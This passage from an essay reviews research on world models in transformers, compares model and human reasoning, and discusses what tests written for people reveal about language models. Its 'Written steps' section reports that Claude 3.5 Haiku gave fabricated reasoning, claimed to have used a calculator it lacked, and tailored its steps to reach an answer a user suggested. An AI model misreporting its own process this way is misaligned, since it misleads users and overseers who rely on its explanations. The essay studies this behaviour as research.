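The 1% chance of a detour applies at every turn. The shortest-path training routes average about 38 turns, and 0.99<sup>38</sup> is 0.68, so about 68% of routes of that length would have no detour. This is almost the same as the 69% that were valid, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid.

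To picture what the models had learned, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw a map that fitted each model's directions. Their program used real streets wherever it could and invented one only when the directions required it. Even the map for the model trained on random routes included streets that were supposed to run north-west but went east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. Random errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct directions, the map was much closer to the real one.

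The drawn map shows how the model's mistakes fit together, but the model itself may not contain a map. The same model handled frequent detours, so an impossible map doesn't mean that its directions are useless.

Its compression score of 0.50 may also be less bad than it sounds. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes and failed the pair if even one contained a mismatch. Suppose, for illustration, that each continuation has 40 turns and that the model treats equivalent states differently once in every 2,000 turns. The chance of no mismatch in all 1,200 turns is then about 55%. A score near one half could therefore come from rare inconsistencies, though the test can't show whether this one did. The shortest-path models' failures on detours are much harder to dismiss.

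One reply to the study is that these models were trained on too narrow a range of routes. They never saw a driver recover from a wrong turn, whereas random routes consist almost entirely of such recoveries. The table supports this reply, as does the similar result for Othello. The model trained on random routes also had more data, 4.7 billion tokens. But the model trained with simulated traffic, which was the same size and had 1.7 billion tokens, handled detours no better than a much smaller model trained on 120 million. The variety of the training data is therefore a more likely explanation than its quantity. If so, the failures come from the training data and don't show that transformers can't learn to navigate.

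Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models on puzzles about where three people sit. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but scored only 0.21 on compression. It often accepted a further statement after one set of clues and rejected the same statement after another set that allowed the same seating plans. All the language models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to 2026 systems.

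### Predicting orbits without forces

A model can also track a state well enough for its own task but be unable to use it for anything else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a transformer that learned to predict planetary orbits, as Kepler did, would also acquire anything like Newton's mechanics, which applies to many other problems.

They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of planets' positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then used a method they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favour some patterns over others when it has too little data to decide between them. Unlike an ordinary probe, which reads a model's activity, this one examines how the model learns:

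1. The researchers choose a world model to test for. Here it is Newton's, in which the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They create many small sets of examples whose answers depend only on that state. For the orbits they made 100 sets of 100 examples.
3. They train a separate copy of the model on each set.
4. They check whether the copies give similar answers for similar states and different answers for different ones, and compare them with a simple learner that receives the true state directly.

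The orbit model did badly. Its copies often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for nearly identical ones.

Vafa and colleagues also trained the model to predict the force between a planet and its sun. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sup>2</sup>, where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses and *r* is the distance. They then used a program to search for a formula that fit the model's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. The program produced five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they ran the program on predictions from the learner that received the true state, it found Newton's law every time.

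These formulas are the program's best fits to poor predictions, not laws the model had stored, and fitting a formula to erratic numbers will produce something odd. The comparison also favours the other learner, which didn't have to work out the state from a list of positions.

Another difficulty is that a light planet would follow nearly the same orbit if it were ten times heavier, so its mass, and therefore the force on it, can't be worked out from its path. To get around this, Vafa and colleagues gave the model two values of the force from each test system, so it only had to work out how the force changed with distance. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, but the law they recovered from it was still wrong, with the force falling exponentially with distance.

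The same paper applies the method to Othello, and the results seem to contradict the earlier ones. The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, then took a transformer that had already learned Othello and trained it on 100 labeled examples. They tested whether it gave the same label to other move sequences that led to the same board. It scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. An untrained transformer scored 0.71, so learning Othello hadn't helped. When the test was whether different boards got different labels, learning Othello lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.62.

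Vafa and colleagues suggest that their models group different boards together when they allow the same legal moves, because the legal moves are all the models need to predict the next move. For every model they tested, two boards were more likely to receive the same label if they had the same legal moves. When they trained one of the models to write out the board, the result often had wrong squares but the right set of legal moves, which they describe as recovering "enough of" the board.

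This doesn't refute the findings of Li and Nanda, who used different networks and trained their probes on far more than 100 examples. Information can be present in a network, and even control its moves, without the network relying on it to learn a new task from a few examples. Relying on the board does have practical value, though, since the models that scored better in these tests were also better at learning to answer new questions about Othello, such as which player has more discs.

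### Smoother coordinates and a shorter memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit model failed because of how Vafa's team set it up. The team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. At the start of training, the network represents neighbouring bins as no more alike than bins on opposite sides of the solar system, so it has to learn which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the original model had learned this only roughly. A circular orbit became four blurred clouds of points, and a model that represents distance so inaccurately can't work out a force that depends on it.

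More training data would help, but the amount needed grows with the number of bins. In a simpler test with points on a wave, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the learned map scaled as *V*<sup>1.33</sup>/*D*<sup>1.15</sup>, where *V* is the number of bins and *D* is the amount of data. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the error the same.

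The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which Vafa's team had found worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that build up as the model predicts one position after another. They added noise to the positions during training to teach the model to cope with imperfect inputs, and ordinary numbers then worked better than bins. With these changes, the transformer learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did.

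To get from Kepler to Newton, they shortened the model's memory. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's next position depends only on its current and previous ones. For a short time step Δ*t*,

**r**<sub>next</sub> ≈ 2**r**<sub>now</sub> − **r**<sub>previous</sub> − (Δ*t*)<sup>2</sup> × *GM* **r**<sub>now</sub>/|**r**<sub>now</sub>|<sup>3</sup>

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* is the sun's mass. A model given a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse and follow it without this formula. Two points aren't enough to determine an ellipse, even if the sun's position is known, so a model with a short memory needs another method. Liu and colleagues report that their long-memory models were Keplerian, while the short-memory ones represented Newton's forces.

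This is good evidence that the original failure doesn't reveal a limit of transformers in general. But the new task was easier. In the data Liu and colleagues generated, one planet orbits a sun whose pull is the same in every example, so the model never has to work out how force depends on mass. Shortening the memory also suited a law the researchers already knew. They reply that such a choice requires little knowledge of the law, but someone studying an unknown process might not know how much memory to allow.

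### Missing competence and narrower competence

A failure shows that a model lacks a competence only if the competence is supposed to cover the case where the model failed. Drivers miss turns and roads close, so the ability to navigate Manhattan has to include recovering from detours. The models trained on shortest paths lack that ability, but they have the narrower competence of planning undisturbed trips, including trips they have never seen.

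The models' impossible maps wouldn't be enough for this verdict, because many people can find their way around a city without being able to draw an accurate map of it. The model trained on random wanderings copes with detours even though, like the others, it has to infer its position from a list of turns and can't read street signs as a driver can. That handicap therefore doesn't excuse the other models' failures on detours.

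The two versions of Othello-GPT should be judged differently. A player who can follow the rules should be able to do so after an unexpected move, and the version trained on championship games usually can't. The version trained on random games can, even though it seems to work out the board from local rules. Those local rules don't work on a larger board, where a person could play at once, so its competence is narrower than a person's. On the ordinary board, they do what a world model would be expected to do, apart from a very small number of errors. A transformer's failure to learn arbitrary labels for boards from 100 examples doesn't count against its ability to pick legal moves, which is a different task.

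The original orbit model can predict orbits but hasn't learned mechanics. Kepler could also predict where a planet would be without being able to calculate the forces on it. The two methods would give different predictions if a collision knocked a planet off course. A model that fits an ellipse to the whole path would at first make errors because it would still be using positions from before the collision, while one that calculates forces would need only two positions from after it. No one has yet reported this test on Liu's models. Like the detours in the taxi experiment, it would check whether a model can still predict correctly after a disruption.

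## How people calculate and reason, and how well they can describe it

Judging a model by its likeness to people requires knowing how people calculate and reason. Psychologists find that people use a mixture of methods to add in their heads. Claude 3.5 Haiku's way of adding 36 and 59 looks strange beside column addition, but column addition is a procedure that schools teach for use on paper.

### Mental arithmetic

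Adults take longer over 9 + 6 than over 2 + 3 and get it wrong more often, which psychologists call the problem-size effect. LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz (1996), in *Selection of procedures in mental addition*, asked adults how they had solved each sum. They concluded that the effect arises mainly because people often work out sums above 10 instead of recalling them, for example by turning 6 + 7 into 6 + 6 + 1 or counting up from 7. Earlier explanations had assumed that adults always recall the answers to simple sums. Recall is still the most common method among practised adults. Children between 8 and 12 show the same pattern.

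People's choice of method also depends on factors unrelated to the arithmetic. In a doctoral thesis, Metcalfe (2010) had people practise sums such as three + four and six + nine, then tested them on sums they hadn't practised, such as four + six. They reported recalling the answer more often when they had practised the same numbers in other sums. In another experiment, the problem-size effect was larger for sums that people heard than for sums they saw in digits, and Metcalfe concluded that hearing a sum encourages people to work it out. Format affects language models too. Llama 3 8B's multiplication scores differed when problems were written in symbols, words or code.

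The psychologist Robert Siegler showed in 1987 how averages can hide this variety. Young children's average times on simple sums suggested that they always counted up from the larger number, so that 2 + 6 became "6, 7, 8". But when asked about each sum, they reported doing this only about a third of the time. On other sums they recalled the answer, guessed, counted from one or broke the sum into easier parts. The timing data supported their reports, since the counting-up theory predicted times well only for sums on which children said they had counted up. Similarly, a single formula such as the helix may fit a model's behaviour over thousands of sums without describing how it solves each one.

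John Seely Brown and Richard Burton analysed subtraction tests from more than a thousand schoolchildren in 1978 and found that many errors came from consistently following a slightly wrong procedure. One common fault is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. A child who does this works out 143 − 28 as 125 instead of 115, but gets 148 − 23 right. If the units digits are random and only the units column can require borrowing, the faulty method gives the right answer 55% of the time. It is as uniform as the correct method and can be applied to numbers of any length, so following a single tidy procedure doesn't guarantee competence.

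People also estimate, and most adults would reject 415 as the answer to 36 + 59 without doing the sum, because it is far too large. They know by heart that 6 + 9 ends in 5, as Claude 3.5 Haiku in effect does. The model is still unusual in combining a rough total with an exact last digit in a single pass, but a critic can't fault it simply for using memorised facts, estimates or several methods at once.

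### Believable conclusions

Even in logic, where an argument's validity depends only on its form, people are influenced by whether they believe the conclusion. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) includes two invalid arguments that show this. One is that all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. The other is that all students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors. Both are invalid because the readers who write essays or are professors may not include any students. But people are much more likely to accept the first, because its conclusion is believable. In an older experiment the paper describes, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

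Psychologists call this a content effect. Lampinen and colleagues looked for it in people and in several language models from 2022 and 2023, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. They wrote new problems so that the models couldn't have seen them in training. On very simple inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, both people and models did well whatever the content. On syllogisms like the ones above, both were more likely to judge an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. For two of the models, Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2, believability affected the answers more than logic did. Problems that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the models, even among problems of the same type.

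The hardest task was the Wason selection task, which psychologists have used since the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, while no letter behind the 3 could break it. Most people choose D and 3. They often do better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show a beer, a soda and the ages 25 and 16.

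Lampinen and colleagues required everyone to pick exactly two cards, so guessing would succeed one time in six. Overall, people didn't do significantly better than that. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The larger models were generally more accurate than people, and two of them beat chance even on arbitrary rules, but they also showed larger content effects. When people made mistakes, they tended to pick the two cards mentioned in the rule, while models more often picked the card that the rule doesn't apply to, such as F.

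Expertise helps less than one might expect. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians solved the arbitrary version less than half the time. If being swayed by content means that a model can't reason, then by the same standard most people can't either, including many mathematicians.

But models and people could get similar scores for different reasons. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may have copied people's mistakes from their training text. Alternatively, models and people may both have learned to favour believable conclusions because such conclusions are usually true. They propose training models on altered data to find out which explanation is right.

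### A circuit for syllogisms

Researchers have also looked inside models for the part that handles logical form. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They gave it unfinished arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and counted it as correct if it gave C a higher probability than B. By activation patching, they traced the computation to a few attention heads:

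1. Some heads find the earlier words "A are" and push the model to repeat what came next, which was B.
2. Other heads detect that B appears in both premises.
3. A head in layer 11 uses this to lower the score of B.
4. Later heads carry C to the end of the text, where it becomes the more likely answer.

The model in effect starts to make a mistake and then corrects it. Performance fell when the researchers replaced the activity of the circuit's heads with averages, and fully recovered when they did the same to every head outside the circuit. The circuit also worked when they used numbers instead of letters, or "each" instead of "all".

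When words replaced the letters, the circuit was still necessary, but it was enough to restore most of the performance only when the premises were true, such as "all men are humans", and not when they were false, such as "all people are blond". The researchers then changed the first term of the argument, which makes no difference to whether C follows. This had almost no average effect with letters, but with words it reduced C's lead over B, although the size of the effect varied greatly between arguments. They concluded that other heads, which carry knowledge about the world, interfere with the circuit.

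Larger and newer models had broadly similar circuits, but content didn't affect them all in the same way:

| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 99% | 40% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 30% | 31% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 81% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Llama and Qwen did worse with false premises, as people would, but the two Pythia models did better with them.

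Kim and colleagues contrast the circuit with human experts, who they say would systematically apply abstract rules of inference. The mathematicians' results on the card task suggest that experts may be less systematic than that. There is a better reason to doubt the circuit, which doesn't depend on comparing it with people. The researchers tested its generality only on valid forms of argument, so a model could do well by naming the term that hasn't been repeated. Given "All cats are animals. All dogs are animals. Therefore, all cats are", that rule would wrongly give "dogs", because "animals" is repeated. GPT-2 Medium was also unreliable on many valid forms. It got 84% right on its best form and 4% on its worst, and the circuit met all of the researchers' conditions for only four of the fifteen forms.

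In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked eight small open models directly whether arguments were valid. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms in which validity and plausibility varied independently. Probes could detect both properties in the models' activity, most easily about three quarters of the way through the layers.

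The researchers then tried to reduce the content effect by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's activity. To find the pattern, they subtracted the model's average activity when it answered wrongly from its average activity when it answered correctly. They tried adding or subtracting this pattern at various strengths. These are the best results for four models:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Content effect before | Content effect after |
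|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% | 73.6% | 44.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 85.1% | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% | 83.3% | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9% | 89.9% | 5.4 | 1.0 |

The content effect in this table is the average of two differences in accuracy, one between plausible and implausible arguments and one between valid and invalid arguments of equal plausibility. The second difference can be large even when content doesn't affect the model's answers. A model that called every argument valid would have an accuracy of 50% and a content effect of 50, close to where Llama 3.2 1B started. Some of Llama's improvement may therefore come from no longer favouring one answer.

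Steering didn't help Llama 3.2 3B until the researchers chose the direction separately for each argument. They compared the model's activity on the argument with its activity on labelled examples, and used the closest matches to decide whether the argument was probably valid. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6%, so the model's activity contained information about validity that its answers didn't fully reflect. However, the method relied partly on the labelled examples to judge validity, so the result doesn't show that the model would reason this well if nothing interfered with its reasoning. The benefits of steering also didn't carry over reliably to other tasks. On a test of deduction from several premises, steering raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy by 4 percentage points but lowered Gemma 2 9B's by 10.

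Beckmann and Queloz cite both papers as evidence that content-based mechanisms can overwhelm a formal circuit. Only Kim and colleagues identified such a circuit, in a small model that is now seven years old. They have good evidence that the circuit is not enough on its own when premises are false, but it is less clear that what it does counts as logic.

### Explaining one's own method

When someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its method of adding emerged separately as training improved its predictions, so the explanation need not match the method.

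People can also be wrong about the causes of their own behaviour. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by applying common ideas about what usually causes it, without observing the actual cause. The model's explanation was similar, since carrying the one is the usual account of how someone adds.

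People's reports of how they do mental arithmetic may also be wrong, even though many studies rely on them. Some psychologists believe that adults solve very small sums, such as 2 + 3, by counting so fast that they don't notice it, though researchers were still debating this in 2025. If these psychologists are right, adults who say they simply remembered the answer are mistaken. These adults can still add, so a false description of its method isn't enough to show that a model can't.

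People do report some things well. Someone who adds two long numbers on paper can usually say correctly that she carried a one, because she did it deliberately and can see it on the page. When there is no written work, researchers can compare a person's report with solution times, as Siegler did. For a model, they can trace the computation, as Lindsey and colleagues did. Their result comes from one small 2024 model, so we can't infer from it how accurately 2026 models describe themselves.

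A model's judgement of what it knows can also go wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it say by default that it can't answer, and other features that suppress these when it recognises a name. It said that it couldn't name a paper by Josh Batson, one of their colleagues. But it recognised the name of the better-known researcher Andrej Karpathy, which weakened the features that would have made it decline, and it credited him with a famous paper he hadn't written. Metcalfe's participants, who reported recalling more answers when the parts of a sum were familiar, may have responded to familiarity in a somewhat similar way.

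### Written steps

Even when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the written steps may not be the ones it took. Anthropic asks whether the model is sometimes "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion". Lindsey and colleagues found both accurate and fabricated steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it needed the square root of 0.64, the tracing showed that it calculated the root of 64, as its written steps implied. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the tracing suggested that it had guessed. When a user suggested an answer to a similar problem, it chose its steps to arrive at that answer.

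In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested whether the steps a model writes before its answer have to mean anything. They trained transformers to solve mazes by writing out the steps of a standard search procedure, A\*, and then giving the route. They trained some of the models on steps from a different maze, which couldn't help solve the one at hand. These models solved mazes about as well as those trained on the correct steps, and in some cases did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Even the models trained on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones and then gave a correct route.

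Writing steps can therefore improve a model's answers even when the steps don't describe how it reached them, possibly because each extra token gives the model more computation before it has to answer. But these small models learned only mazes, so the results don't show that written steps are always irrelevant. In written column addition, for example, changing a carry should change the next digit. Researchers can test whether the steps matter by altering one and checking whether the answer changes to match.

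### Whether people can override their shortcuts

Beckmann and Queloz trust people's understanding more than models' because people can override their shortcuts and look for simpler principles. They quote Einstein's remark that science aims to cover the most facts with the fewest assumptions.

The card task is a fair test of the first part of this claim, because the shortcut is obvious once someone points it out. Peter Wason, who devised the task, explained the mistake to participants and gave them examples, but very few then answered completely correctly. Taking more time helped some of Lampinen's participants, but only with realistic rules. Mathematical training also helps, but mathematicians still got the task wrong more than half the time. So people can override this shortcut, but most don't do so reliably, even with help.

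Some models can do it as well. A strong model showed large content effects until Lampinen and colleagues prompted it to reason step by step, which brought it to fairly high accuracy on arbitrary and nonsense rules. This worked best when the prompt included examples of exactly the right kind of reasoning, so the researchers supplied some of the control that Beckmann and Queloz have in mind. Wason's participants also had examples, though, and gained little from them. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that models have some features that monitor what the model knows, but describe these as scattered checks without overall control.

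The second part of the claim, about seeking simpler principles, is more plausible for science than for one person doing the four-card task. Logicians worked out the rules of valid inference over many centuries by writing them down and correcting each other. Most people who use those rules learned them from someone else, as they learned column addition. If we trust human reasoning because of this shared effort, then a model working alone should be compared with a person working alone, who often follows a shortcut without noticing.

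### Which human standards survive

Most people could not meet a standard that required them to use one method for every sum, ignore content when judging an argument and describe their own processing accurately. A critic who uses this standard to deny that models are competent, while crediting people who also fail it, is engaging in anthropofabulation.

This doesn't excuse the model's mistakes. An argument's validity doesn't depend on who accepts it, and a lawyer who uses a model to check arguments needs it to detect a flaw no matter how many people would have missed it. Comparing the model with people can show only that a particular failure is compatible with the kind of competence we ordinarily credit to people.

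A more useful human standard is the ability to improve with suitable help. A teacher who finds a child subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column can explain borrowing and then set new problems. If the child gets them right, she has learned something general. Researchers can test a model the same way, by showing it worked examples and then giving it problems that those examples don't answer. This separates a system that can use a correction from one that only repeats it, without requiring the model to learn as a child does.

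Any comparison also has to specify which people the model is compared with. A model that solves half of a set of arbitrary card problems does better than Lampinen's participants and about as well as the mathematicians or slightly better, but probably worse than a logician with plenty of time and a pencil. If a critic compares a model's quick answer with the logician's considered one, the model may do worse because the logician had time and a pencil.

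## What tests written for people show about language models

A short exam can test whether a child can subtract because teachers know how children go wrong. Children who haven't learned to borrow usually make one of a few known mistakes, such as always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger. An examiner can set problems that expose those mistakes, and a child who gets several of these problems right has probably learned to borrow.

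Researchers often test language models with questions written for people, including school exams, medical exams and psychologists' puzzles. A model that works differently from people may also fail differently, so it may pass a test without having the concept being tested, or fail despite having it.

### What a pass or a fail is worth

Suppose an examiner thinks that a test taker is as likely to have a concept as not. Takers who have it pass 95% of the time, and takers who lack it pass 5% of the time. After a pass, her confidence that the taker has the concept should be

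0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 95%

If test takers who lack the concept pass half the time, the same result raises her confidence only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50), or about 66%. The table also shows the opposite problem, where test takers who have the concept often fail. All the figures are invented.

| Takers with the concept who pass | Takers without it who pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
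|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

We can't tell which row applies to a model just from the fact that it works differently. A critic who dismisses a pass because the exam was meant for people assumes that models often pass without the concept, and a defender who dismisses a fail assumes that they often fail despite having it. Both need evidence about how models behave on that kind of test.

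### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turned the examiner's reasoning into a formal definition. They named it after Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them. The definition has four parts:

- An *interpretation* of a concept is a function *f* that assigns 1 to every piece of text it treats as a valid use of the concept and 0 to every other. Write *c* for the correct interpretation.
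- *F*<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that people might hold. For haikus it contains the correct pattern of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and perhaps the mistaken pattern 5, 8 and 5.
- A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions that only the correct interpretation passes, among those in *F*<sub>h</sub>. If *f* is in *F*<sub>h</sub> and agrees with *c* on the whole keystone, then *f* = *c*.
- A model has *potemkin understanding* if its interpretation agrees with *c* on the keystone but differs from *c* somewhere else.

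Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams for people are valid tests of models only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. Their definition supports a weaker requirement, that every wrong interpretation a model might hold leads to a wrong answer somewhere on the exam. An examiner therefore needs to know how models fail, but the models' mistakes can be quite unlike ours. The definition also concerns only answers, so Block's lookup table would count as understanding a concept if it never gave a wrong answer about it.

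The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of biases. They used the definition of each concept as its keystone, on the assumption that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers set it three further tasks:

- **Classification:** decide whether something is an example of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme.
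- **Generation:** produce an example that meets certain conditions, such as a game in which a particular player has a strictly dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do.
- **Editing:** change something so that it becomes an example or stops being one, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

These are the shares of wrong answers for four of the models and for all seven together:

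| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The paper's own figures for classification are twice as high, at 0.55 for all seven models. Guessing would get half of these yes-or-no questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

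A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the results. The doubling does make them easy to misread, but it corrects for lucky guesses. If a model knew 45% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would be wrong about 28% of the time, and doubling that error rate gives the 55% it didn't know. The post also mistakenly halves the generation and editing figures, although the paper says that it doubled only the classification values.

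The post's other objections are stronger. Students do memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't show understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues also didn't give the tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly, though they give examples of failures that they think no person who understood the concept would make. Some of the tasks may be hard for anyone. For example, they tested knowledge of psychological biases by having models classify 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and scored the answers against behavioural scientists' labels. The critic still guesses that people would do better than the models, and calls the results some evidence that models generalise badly.

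Mancoridis and colleagues partly answered the objection about definitions. In a simulation, they also required a model to classify several examples correctly before crediting it with passing the keystone. A model that met this requirement was only modestly more likely to get ten further examples right.

Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether models answer consistently. A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then had to identify which it was in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, less than 2%. When models wrote and answered new questions on a topic and then marked the answers, their marks contradicted their own answers about 31% of the time. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model may also approve its own mistakes. But the measure also counts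 slips in answering or marking as misunderstanding, so it isn't a lower bound on how often models lack a concept.

In one of the main examples from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't. They think no person would give this combination of answers, and take it as a sign that the model's grasp of the concept is incoherent. But GPT-4o may have understood the scheme and had trouble finding a word that fitted it. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by making the word easier to find, perhaps by offering a list of candidates, and seeing whether the failures stop. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates it reports don't describe 2026 systems.

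Some models can get right answers without using the question. Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Illusion* reports a test of Centaur, a language model trained on data from psychological experiments to predict people's choices in 160 tasks. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the task descriptions with an instruction to choose option A. Centaur still chose the answers to the original questions. The rest of the text was presumably enough to identify those answers, so Centaur's score on the original questions was poor evidence that it had understood the tasks.

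### The rules behind right answers

In the studies of potemkins, a model's failures on other questions cast doubt on its pass. Another approach is to examine how the model reached its correct answers. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a simpler relative of the ARC puzzles. The solver has to infer a rule from example pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, or above and below.

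Models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. The researchers gave 480 puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for the rule as well as the grid. They compared these with answers that people had given in an earlier study, where the grids were pictures. They then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or incorrect. These are the results when the models could also run Python code:

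| Solver | Grids correct | Of those: intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 matched people's accuracy, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appear least often, sort them and take the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but the digits are arbitrary labels for the colours, so the rule could fail if someone numbered them differently. In another puzzle, the solver has to find the shape at the bottom of a pile. Claude picked the colour that filled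 the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle, which worked only because the bottom shapes happened to be the most covered up.

The difference between models and people may be smaller than it looks. If all of the unclassifiable human rules were unintended or incorrect, people's share of such rules would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true figure could be well above 7%. People also never saw the digits, so they couldn't have used rules about them. Beger and colleagues accept that people who received digits might take similar shortcuts. They argue that a high score doesn't establish human-like abstraction, and that holds whatever people would have done.

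The rules also come from the models' own statements, which can misdescribe how a model works. Beger and colleagues found that each of the three models' stated rules matched the grids it produced in more than 92% of the text puzzles they could judge. This check catches stated rules that have nothing to do with the answer, but it can't distinguish between two rules that give the same grid, such as "take the middle colour" and Claude's rule about rare digits, and those are the cases that matter. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, they classified each model's rule the same way every time in only just over half of them.

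An unintended rule can still be general. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to erase a magenta cell if it touched an empty area connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues classify this as using connections between neighbouring cells in place of the concept of containment. Yet a place is outside a closed shape exactly when an unblocked path leads from it to the edge, so the idea behind the rule is general. Gemini's version applies to only one colour and would miss the middle of a solid block, which doesn't touch any empty cells, but these faults would limit the rule just as much if a person had thought of it.

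### More test grids and different symbols

New grids are a better way to tell general rules from narrow ones. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles of this kind, each with ten test grids. They tested open models, and the best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

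If the model had known the right rule for every puzzle and made random errors on 37% of grids, it would have solved all ten grids in only about 1% of puzzles. So it must do much better on some puzzles than on others. But the 23% also understates how often it found the rule, because a solver that knew the rule and got one grid in ten wrong would complete all ten only 35% of the time. Too few examples may also have hurt the model's performance. A small network that Mondorf and colleagues trained only on these puzzles fully solved 2% of them after three examples of each, and 58% after 24.

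The eight language models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new puzzles. The original puzzles have been public since 2023 and may have been in the models' training data, though the new ones may simply be harder.

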